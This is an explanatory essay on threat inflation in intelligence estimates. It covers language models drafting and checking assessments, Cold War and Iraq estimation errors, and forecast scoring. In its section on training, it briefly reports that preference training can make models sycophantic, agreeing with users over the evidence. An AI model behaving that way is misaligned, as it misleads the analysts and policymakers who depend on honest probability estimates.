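# Threat inflation when AI systems assist national security intelligence analysis

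## What is threat inflation, and where does AI enter intelligence analysis?

Threat inflation means stating an adversary's capability, hostile intent or likelihood of attack as greater than the available evidence supports. The term comes from the study of foreign policy, where scholars have mostly applied it to political leaders, especially to the George W. Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003. It applies equally to intelligence agencies, whose analysts produce estimates, which are judgements about something that nobody on their own side knows directly, such as the size of a weapons stockpile, a plan or a future event. An estimate that is too high can lead a government to arm against a danger that does not exist, while one that is too low can cause it to miss the preparations for a real attack.

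Intelligence agencies have begun to use language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request, in their analysis. A language model can sort incoming reports, translate and summarise them, draft conclusions and check drafts written by others. Whether it would raise or lower threat estimates depends on where in the process analysts use it and on what counts as inflation, which scholars dispute.

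### What scholars mean by inflation

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, start by defining threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They concede that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find this definition imperfect. It is hard to apply to AI because "attempt" implies intent. A language model that writes "will" where the evidence supports "may" is not trying to win support for a war, but the reader still gets the same exaggerated impression of the threat.

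The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* defines threat inflation more broadly, as any "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger", whether or not the speaker lies. Its main example is describing a worst case without saying how likely it is. Someone who warns a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by citing skiers who died in the Canadian Rockies inflates the danger without lying. This definition suits machines better because it depends on the words used and not on the speaker's motives. But the chapter acknowledges that prudent warning and inflation are hard to tell apart when the speaker's job is to warn, and warning is a large part of what intelligence agencies are for.

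Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, tried to draw that line. Kaufmann gives four signs, any one of which separates inflation from "ordinary conservatism":

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible;
- worst-case claims on a whole range of questions that have little to do with one another;
- double standards for evidence, so that an alarming report passes where an equally weak reassuring one fails;
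- circular reasoning.

The second sign is the most useful for judging a language model, because a tester can put hundreds of unrelated questions to it in an afternoon. Honest errors on unrelated questions should include both overstatements and understatements of the threat. If nearly all of them are overstatements, something other than the evidence is producing them.

Kaufmann blames the errors over Iraq on senior officials rather than the intelligence agencies, arguing that the officials knew what policy they wanted and picked the assessments that served it. The Cato chapter extends this argument to estimates of danger in general, which it describes as "more servants of policy preferences than their cause". Thrall and Cramer summarise other scholars' psychological explanations, which place the fault earlier. Iraq had sought nuclear weapons before, so both the administration and the agencies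 may have read its obstruction of inspectors as concealment. An AI drafting tool inside an agency can do little to cause or cure inflation that happens only after an estimate has left the agency. But if inflation begins when someone reads ambiguous evidence in light of what they already expect, a tool that reads the evidence first is used at the point where the error starts.

### Capability, intent and likelihood of attack

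Capability is what an adversary could do, such as how many missiles it has, how far they fly, and how soon it could build a nuclear bomb. Intent is what its leaders want to do. Likelihood of attack is the chance that they will attack within some period, given what they would lose by doing so. An estimate can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

The claims about Iraq that Kaufmann collects show how easily capability, intent and likelihood are confused. On capability, officials maintained that Iraq was close to acquiring nuclear weapons and already held chemical and biological ones. On intent, they described Saddam Hussein as a nearly undeterrable aggressor. They mostly discussed what he might do, not how likely it was. In March 2003 Bush warned that terrorists with Iraqi weapons "could one day kill hundreds of thousands of people", and gave no probability. US intelligence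 analysts had given a rough one the previous October, when they judged Hussein unlikely to start an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons. The public heard much more about the government's alarming view of the arsenal than about its fairly calm view of whether Iraq would use it.

A Brown University paper, *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and Resulting Nuclear Paradox*, argues that Russia's conventional forces proved weaker in Ukraine than many Americans had imagined. Russia's hostile intent was real, however, since it did invade.

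Errors on one question can also cause errors on another. In Kaufmann's example of circular reasoning, officials took Hussein's hostility as evidence that the weapons existed, and took the weapons as evidence of his hostility. The fundamental attribution error, a well-studied psychological bias, has a similar but less obvious effect. People tend to explain a rival's arms purchases by the rival's aggressive nature, but their own by the situation they face. This leads them to treat a finding about capability as a finding about intent without any new evidence.

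Small exaggerations also compound. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance that an adversary has a working weapon, a 40% chance that its leaders want to use it if they have it, and a 50% chance that they go ahead if both are true. The chance of attack is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Adding ten percentage points at each step hardly looks alarmist, but it raises the result to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18%, nearly double the original estimate.

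### A cautious decision does not need an inflated estimate

Realist scholars, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states in a world without a common government, doubt that much of this should be called inflation. In Thrall and Cramer's account of the realist view, leaders can never be certain what other states intend, so they have to consider the worst case seriously, and what critics later call inflation was mostly prudence under uncertainty. This argument has some merit as a defense of acting on a small probability, but it does not justify reporting that probability as a large one.

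Suppose that precautions against an attack always work and impose a loss of 1 unit, while an unprevented attack causes a loss of 20. If the probability of attack is *p*, the expected loss is 20*p* without precautions and 1 with them, so acting is better whenever *p* is above 5%. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is 2 without precautions and 1 with them. An honest estimate of 10% therefore already gives a minister sufficient reason to act, and the analyst has no need to report 50%.

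Reporting 50% to be on the safe side can do harm even if the minister would act either way, because other people use the same estimate to decide about other measures. Suppose another department has only a drastic measure available, at a cost of 6, which is worth taking only if the probability of an attack is above 30%. At the true figure of 10%, the department would spend 6 to avoid an average loss of 2, but at a reported 50% the average loss looks like 10 and the measure looks sensible. The threshold also depends on facts that the analyst may not have. If the minister's precautions stop only half of all attacks, they are worth taking only above 10%, so the minister's easy decision becomes evenly balanced. The person who knows the costs should therefore set the threshold, and can do so only if the analyst hasn't already added a hidden margin to the estimate.

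Understating the probability also does harm. If an analyst reports 3% when the evidence supports 10%, the reported figure falls below the minister's threshold for acting. By not acting, the minister saves 1 but loses 2 on average.

The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* accuses American officials of justifying defence spending with worst cases while ignoring how probable those cases are and what the defences cost.

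The realists have a stronger argument, which is that when an estimate is made, one usually cannot know which reading of a threat is implausible. This is largely true of a single estimate, since the absence of an attack is compatible with a probability of either 10% or 50%. But overestimation can become visible across many estimates. If an agency gives a 50% probability to each of a hundred separate events and ten of them happen, its figures were too high, even if each one looked reasonable at the time. Estimates are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the outcomes, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. Checking calibration requires knowing the outcomes, and for questions about hidden stockpiles, the answer may come late or never.

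### How a language model comes to write an estimate

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. When a user asks about a missile brigade, the model composes a reply piece by piece, based on what its training makes probable given the question and any reports the user has supplied. What it writes about an unfamiliar adversary may therefore depend heavily on how people have written about such adversaries. The model could overstate a threat if that writing dwells on worst cases, or understate it if the writing dwells on threats that came to nothing.

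Developers then apply preference training. People or automated systems rate which of several answers is better, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. This training does much to make chatbots helpful, but it is a poor way to teach forecasting, at least by itself, because raters do not know what will happen. A rater comparing "10%" with "50%" for the chance of an attack next spring has to judge by something other than accuracy, perhaps tone or apparent expertise. Ratings may also favour answers that agree with the user, and researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy.

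Calibration means the same for a model as for a person, but a model can give a sound percentage when asked for one and then write a paragraph on the same question whose wording suggests a quite different probability. This matters for intelligence assessments because they consist largely of prose.

### One assessment from collection to policymaker

Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet or watch a missile site, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. Services have traditionally organised this work as a cycle, which *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides into collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. When a service uses a language model in this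 cycle, it delegates work again, this time to the model.

In a hypothetical case, a hostile state moves missile launchers towards a border, and satellites photograph them. In an intercepted call, an officer uses a word that could mean "exercise" or "operation". A human source has heard from a colleague that the president may have approved an attack. These three items arrive among thousands of others.

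A language model can act almost as soon as the material comes in. It can translate a call, which requires it to settle on particular words, and then decide which of thousands of items an analyst should see first. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, counts filtering and translation among the tasks that suit AI and make an analyst more efficient. Both tasks can still lead an analyst to overstate or understate a threat. If the filter favours dramatic items, everything the analyst sees may point to war. If it favours items that resemble last year's exercise, it may bury the one report that does not fit. In either case, the analyst can learn little from the selected items about what the filter left out.

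The next step is summary. The source has the information second-hand and says only that the president "may" have approved. Shortening this to "source reports presidential approval" makes it easier to read but removes both reasons for doubt.

An analyst then writes the assessment, including its key judgements, which are the main conclusions at the front and often the only part a senior reader sees. A model can propose wording, suggest hypotheses and frame the question. Pfaff thinks its influence on hypotheses and framing matters more than any single sentence. An analyst who starts from "when will the attack come?" will write a different paper from one who starts from "is this an exercise?". Pfaff calls generative AI "a co-author of analytic reasoning" and warns that analysts under time pressure may accept its text uncritically. The warning is plausible, but it rests on theories of cognition,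 and Pfaff's research note reports no experiment on analysts.

Before release, senior colleagues review the draft against the analytic standards, the formal rules for intelligence analysis. A model can also help by comparing the draft with these rules. But if the same model wrote the draft, its check is not a fully independent second opinion, because whatever led it to overstate the threat may also lead it to miss the overstatement. Partly for this reason, Pfaff recommends using several models together with human judgement.

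The policymaker gets a finished document. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that between such documents, the analyst's judgement has existed only in the analyst's head. A reader who wants to know how firm the "approval" was therefore has to find the analyst and ask. A reader in a hurry could instead have another language model shorten the document again.

### What agencies have disclosed

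Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, gave the fullest public description of current plans in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he promised analysts AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. They would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, assist with triage and flag trends for people to examine. Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That may be true, but key judgements present analysts' conclusions to readers, and on this description AI would help both to write and to check them. Ellis also said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, and expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

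In the same speech, Ellis disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was written with no human involvement, while Government Executive says only that AI generated it, which does not rule out human editing. The weaker claim is safer to rely on. Semafor adds that both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were using AI in some form by 2024.

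Military use has gone further, or at least more of it has been made public. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, places Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings data from many sources onto one screen. The system's tools can merge intelligence, track objects, propose courses of action and estimate collateral damage. "Intelligence assessments" could therefore mean a judgement of what Iran's leaders intended, or only a description of what was at a given set of coordinates. The published reports do not make clear which is meant.

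RUSI also describes a US strike on a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. The commentary calls this a human error but treats it as almost certain that AI-enabled tools played some part in preparing the strike. A tool can pass on bad data without adding any error of its own.

Hours before the strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ellis, without naming the company, said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and would spread its business across several suppliers. A finding about one model's bias may therefore not hold for the model that replaces it.

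Adoption has sped up since. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). Collins also relays a report that the National Security Agency would begin a reorganisation in October, with a new centre for AI, and complete it by January 2027. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), the CIA director said that acquiring a major piece of technology used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now wants to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe spoke of taking "smart risks" and insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". He mentioned no test of whether a model's estimates run high or low, which is a separate question from whether the software is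 secure. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would also take charge of the White House's AI portfolio.

Less is publicly known about how British agencies use AI. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, a campaign group's report of 3 November 2026, infers that they are "likely" using it for summaries, translation and finding key information in a "sea of data", among other tasks. The group's companion article, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, describes such use as almost entirely secret. Both pieces are mainly about surveillance and rights, and neither establishes whether a model has ever helped to draft a British threat assessment.

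The American disclosures have large gaps too. Ellis, as reported, did not name the subject of the AI-generated report or the model that produced it. None of the officials' statements gives an error rate for AI-assisted estimates or shows how often analysts reject a model's wording. RUSI found that the degree of human oversight over the AI functions used in Iran "remains unclear". Some of this information may exist but be classified. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University and writes in a personal capacity, suggests that the rules are unfinished, and lists "How do we audit AI's influence?" among the questions that current policy cannot answer.

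## How have intelligence agencies misjudged adversaries before?

Checking an old intelligence estimate requires the declassified document and a reliable later count, and both exist for many Cold War estimates. The most useful documents are National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed written judgements of the American intelligence agencies, in which an agency can record its dissent in a footnote. In these documents the agencies overestimated Soviet intercontinental forces in the late 1950s, underestimated them in the 1960s and mostly overestimated them again from the late 1970s. They also underestimated Iraq's weapons in 1990 and overestimated them in 2002. Some of the later errors came from people determined not to repeat an earlier one.

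### The bomber gap

In July 1955, American air attachés at an air display in Moscow counted ten Bison heavy bombers flying past, then nine, then another nine. The Bison was a new jet that looked capable of reaching the United States. US Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown, which meant that production was running much faster than anyone had guessed. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, by CIA historians, concludes that the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past repeatedly in different formations, and that these were probably all the Bisons they had. But in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, Fred Kaplan writes that analysts suggested this explanation years later and nobody ever confirmed it.

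The display mattered more because it fitted what analysts already believed. They knew the floor space of the only factory that made the Bison bomber. They assumed that the factory worked two shifts, built aircraft in batches of ten and would become more efficient, and that a second factory would follow. They also had American targeting studies showing that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit every target Air Force Intelligence thought they wanted to hit.

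In a March 1956 estimate, which the CIA's historians reprint, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison bombers and 35 Bears, which were slower and propeller-driven. They expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They admitted that they could not estimate the future force "with a confidence that satisfies us", and that they had relied partly on their own idea of what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

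A group of CIA economists found that the forecast of Soviet bomber strength was too high by reading the numbers painted on the aircraft's tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was building in batches of five, at about half the assumed rate. By May 1957, Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, according to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The forecast for the middle of that year was about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. The officials responsible for the estimates nevertheless put off publishing a correction, because they wanted several more months of evidence and doubted that it was wise to revise one part of the military forecast separately from the rest.

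Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never had more than about 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, although forecasts had been for 700 to 800. The agencies overestimated the number of tankers, which refuel bombers in flight, by even more. In 1954 they expected the Soviets to have 850 by 1959, but the Soviets acquired about 70. American bombers depended on tankers, so American analysts assumed that Soviet bombers would too.

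### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, fear of its missiles replaced fear of its bombers. Kaplan argues that the estimators had no solid evidence for their forecast of 500 ICBMs and had kept the number from their bomber forecast, in effect crossing out "bombers" and writing in "ICBMs". *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House note, compares two successive annual estimates. The forecast of heavy bombers and tankers for 1960 fell from 400–600 in the first to 100–200 in the second, which also allowed for 500 ICBMs in 1962. This fits Kaplan's account, though it doesn't prove how anyone arrived at the figure.

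In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but it actually had four. Every member of the US Intelligence Board, which approved the estimate, thought more than 200 unlikely, according to the published text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

The analysts knew that the Soviets were testing the missile, and most took the tests as a sign that deployment would follow. But they could not find a deployed missile. In spring 1960 a working group went through about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test centre. Air Force Intelligence replied that the search was missing the evidence, and nobody could refute this because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. CIA analysts did have a reason for doubt, because judging by American experience, a programme of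 the size forecast would need up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

The agencies also disagreed about a long pause in the tests during 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, while the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. An analyst who treats both testing and a halt in testing as evidence of deployment has no way to lower the estimate based on what happens at the test range.

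Institutional interest explains part of the error. The Air Force gave the highest figures, and a large Soviet force would justify its own bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy gave the lowest figures and came closest to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy doesn't prove they were impartial. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its figures were still far too high. Garthoff therefore puts more weight on the shortage of information and a habit of preferring the worst case. Estimators thought that a figure that was too low could bring disaster, while one that was too high would only lead to unnecessary defense spending, but ministers should weigh those risks when they decide how to act on an estimate.

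Better evidence ended the dispute over the missile gap. Satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the gap a hoax. That June, the main US estimate was still that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBMs, with individual agencies' estimates ranging from "a few" to 125. By September, according to a memorandum published by the State Department, officials thought the main figure was "probably too high", and later that month the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. The Soviets had decided not to deploy many of their first ICBM, which was huge and awkward to fuel.

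During the same years, the agencies badly underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, but the force reached 709. They also forecast about 700 medium bombers, less than half the true number. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary sees the world as one's own side does. American planners focused on attacks between the two homelands and treated Europe as a side theatre, while Soviet planners saw Europe as the location of their nearest enemy forces. The same assumption led the agencies to overstate the threat to America and understate the threat to its allies.

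### Too few missiles, then Team B

After 1961, satellites let US intelligence agencies count existing Soviet launchers accurately, but their forecasts went from too high to too low. In 1964 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which dissented from the estimate, expected no more than 900.

The estimators had assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no sign that Moscow was trying to "outstrip or even match the US" in intercontinental weapons. Garthoff finds the estimators' reasoning hard to understand, because the United States had the same aim yet was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The estimators could use photographs of silos to correct their count each year, but not to learn how many more Soviet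 leaders meant to dig.

These low forecasts made the actual build-up more alarming. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed the agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. In 1976 they persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to give three groups of outside experts the same secret material and let them write competing assessments. "Team B" usually means the group that dealt with Soviet objectives, headed by the historian Richard Pipes. This group concluded that the Soviets might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

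Team B's specific forecasts did poorly. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also expected a mobile missile defence, which they never fielded. It saw no economic limit on Soviet strategic forces just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. It even treated the lack of evidence for a new way of detecting submarines as ominous. This is close to Kaufmann's double standard, because a report of such a device would presumably have seemed ominous too.

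Historians and former officials still disagree about the Team B exercise. Garthoff, who had drafted estimates at the CIA, writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong and that its corrections always enlarged the threat. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the exercise for exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation. The defence has a good case on mirror-imaging, and Garthoff's own account of the medium-range missiles supports it. But the figures suggest that Team B replaced the estimates with worse ones, even where it was right about why they were weak.

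In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate's intelligence committee declined to judge which team's estimates were correct. It considered outside review legitimate and praised the groups that dealt with technical questions, but found that the membership of the group on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the result because it represented one segment of opinion. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate.

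Garthoff thinks that Team B changed the official estimates very little, but they were too high anyway. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecast of Soviet intercontinental warheads exceeded the number later deployed. From 1977 to 1980 the agencies also overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, because tests had gone better than expected and perhaps partly to compensate for having understated it before. This added to fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a surprise attack could destroy America's land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even if Moscow had been capable of such an attack, it would probably have gained little, since the outcome was highly uncertain and the United States could have retaliated with other nuclear forces.

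### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

The two errors about Iraq followed the same pattern in reverse. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb but did not know how large its programme was. When the bombing began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, reports that UN inspectors eventually found more than twenty. One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium used large electromagnets, a technique the Americans had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it.

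In October 2002, with Congress about to vote on war, US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in less than three weeks. They stated in the key judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme.

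After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Soldiers found chemical shells from before 1991, but nobody found the stockpile described in the estimate.

The Robb-Silberman Commission, appointed by President Bush, found in 2005 that almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's alleged mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. American defence intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports from him, which made one man's claims look like a large body of evidence. Another source seemed to confirm part of the story. Defence intelligence had already warned that this second source was a fabricator, but the analysts writing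 the prewar estimate of Iraq's weapons did not connect the warning with his report. A language model reading Curveball's reports would have had no reliable way to tell that they came from one man unless the reports identified him.

In 2002, analysts assessing Iraq's chemical weapons thought they saw growing activity at suspect sites, but part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing those sites more often. In assessing Iraq's nuclear programme, the agencies relied heavily on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought they were better suited to artillery rockets, and the tubes did turn out to be for rockets.

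The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report found that most of the major key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. The committee gave particular attention to what it called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the old doubts forward, so that a "probably" in one paper could become a fact on which the next paper relied. Britain's Butler Review, published the same month, found that the government's public dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. The dossier claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, but did not explain that this referred to battlefield munitions.

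Whether policymakers pressed the analysts is still disputed. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had coerced analysts into changing their judgements. The Robb-Silberman Commission agreed, but added that the climate did not encourage scepticism. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the CIA, supported this view in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. American analysts resisted the claim that Iraq and al-Qaeda were close partners, even though they faced the most pressure on that question.

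Paul Pillar, who was then the senior American intelligence officer for the region, disagreed in a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that analysts knew which answers their readers wanted, and that reports supporting the case for war got through more easily than reports against it. This kind of pressure can work without anyone making a threat, so an inquiry may find little evidence of it. Jervis's comparison with other countries shows that the agencies could have made the central mistake without pressure, but pressure may still have contributed to their certainty. Suspecting hidden weapons was reasonable given Iraq's record, and much of what was wrong with the estimate was how certain it was.

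The inquiries also connected the two errors about Iraq. According to the Robb-Silberman Commission, the shock of 1991 helped to reverse the burden of proof, so that analysts in effect looked for evidence that Iraq had no such weapons. A government that has destroyed its stockpile in secret has trouble providing that evidence. The Butler Review likewise found that overreaction to earlier errors had coloured British assessments, creating a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the accepted view.

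### Surprise in Israel and India

Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt and Syria mass their forces in the autumn of 1973 and still rated war as unlikely. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They called this "the concept". It had been a fair summary of Egyptian thinking until late 1972, when President Sadat decided on a limited war for which he did not need those weapons. The Israelis continued to rely on it after that.

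A false alarm made Israeli military intelligence more confident in its judgment before the 1973 war. In May of that year, Israel took expensive precautions against an attack that the head of military intelligence considered unlikely, and no attack came. On 5 October he again thought an attack unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

American intelligence agencies also misjudged intent when they failed to foresee India's nuclear tests of May 1998. India had been able to test since 1974, when it first did so, and the party that had just won power had promised in its manifesto to introduce nuclear weapons. American officials assumed that the new government would weigh the penalties as they would, and hold back. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the CIA's inquiry, identified this mindset as a cause. India had also learned to hide its preparations. In 1995, American diplomats had stopped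 a planned test by confronting India with satellite evidence, which also showed India what the satellites could see.

Garthoff records a similar case from 1962, when the American agencies unanimously judged that the Soviets probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba.

### Russia in 2022

American and British agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but overestimated how well its army would fight. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russia failed to take the city and withdrew from its outskirts within six weeks. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to fight. Analysts could count Russian tanks and missiles much more easily than they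 could judge corruption, poor planning or either side's morale.

French intelligence made almost the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French defence staff, said his country's services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously expensive and concluded that Russia would choose another course. They were right about the cost, but Russia invaded anyway. Russian leaders apparently shared the American view of their army, so an attack looked more attractive to them than to the French. To forecast what an adversary will do, an analyst has to estimate how strong its leaders think they are, even though those leaders may be wrong.

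### Why famous failures do not show which error is commoner

These cases became famous because of what followed, usually a war, a surprise or a costly arms programme. Suppose an agency makes 100 overestimates and 100 underestimates. If one underestimate in ten leads to a surprise and an inquiry, and one overestimate in fifty leads to a needless war and an inquiry, historians will have ten famous underestimates and two famous overestimates, even though the agency made both errors equally often. Different odds could make overestimates the more famous error. History books also leave out the estimates that were right.

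Overestimates are also harder to detect than underestimates. An attack exposes the analyst who called it unlikely, but when no attack comes, the analyst who predicted one can reply, sometimes correctly, that the warning led to precautions that deterred the enemy.

Complete series of estimates are better evidence than famous cases. Garthoff cites an internal CIA review of forecasts from 1974 to 1986, which found that the agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or modernised Soviet weapons systems and underestimated only one. But the review covers one adversary in one period, and a similar count of the ICBM forecasts made between 1963 and 1968 would show more underestimates than overestimates. Finding out how often agencies overestimate adversaries in general would require scoring large numbers of ordinary forecasts.

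The causes of these errors don't show whether agencies tend to overestimate or underestimate threats, since only some push estimates in a fixed direction. Worst-case assumptions raise estimates by definition. Military services usually gain from a larger threat, though a rival service may gain from a smaller one. Mirror-imaging, extrapolating from a few observations, counting one source repeatedly and reusing old judgements can push estimates either way, depending on the analyst's starting assumptions. The effect of policy pressure depends on the policy, and a government that wants to avoid a war may prefer to hear that none is coming. Adversaries may also exaggerate or conceal what they are doing. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and India hid its preparations for a nuclear test.

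Judging analysts by their latest failure easily leads to overcorrection. An analyst who gives a 20% chance of attack in each of five similar crises should expect about one attack. When that attack comes, the 20% estimate will look like a blunder, and superiors may demand higher figures. If the analyst moves to 50% and the true rate is still one in five, the new estimates will be much too high. It is better to find and fix the step that failed. After the bomber gap, the agencies corrected their count of Soviet bombers but largely kept their assumptions about what the Soviets wanted, which then helped produce the missile gap.

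| Case | Estimate | What emerged | Error | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1955–57 | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Never more than about 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high | Extrapolation from a few sightings; assumed Soviet requirements |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | 140–200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high | Worst-case assumptions; reused judgements; institutional interest; Soviet boasts |
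| Soviet ICBMs, 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low | Assumption that the Soviets wanted only a minimum deterrent |
| Israel, 1973 | Low probability of war | Attack by Egypt and Syria | Too low | Outdated view of Egyptian intent; earlier false alarm |
| Team B, 1976 | 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 | Too high | One-sided panel; worst-case assumptions; reaction to earlier low forecasts |
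| Iraq's nuclear programme, before 1991 | Two nuclear sites on the target list | More than twenty sites | Too low | Concealment; neglect of an old technology |
| India, 1998 | No test expected | Nuclear tests in May | Too low | Mirror-imaging; concealment |
| Iraq, 2002 | 100–500 tonnes of chemical agent; biological weapons; active nuclear programme | No such stockpile and no active programmes | Too high | One source counted many times; layering; reaction to 1991; policy pressure (disputed) |
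| Russia, 2022 | Kyiv could fall within days | Russian retreat from Kyiv | Too high on capability, right on intent | Counting equipment; misjudging morale and competence |

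## How is inflation measured, and how do human analysts score?

To score a forecast, an agency needs the analyst's probability, a record of whether the event happened, and a rule for comparing the two. The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. If *f* is the probability that an analyst gave to an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts, then:

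Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone with perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. An analyst who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 70%, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Squaring removes the direction of an error, so a study of threat inflation also needs the signed bias, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened:

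Signed bias = (1/*N*) × Σ*f* − (1/*N*) × Σ*o*

When the events are threats, a positive signed bias means the analyst overestimated them and a negative one means the analyst underestimated them.

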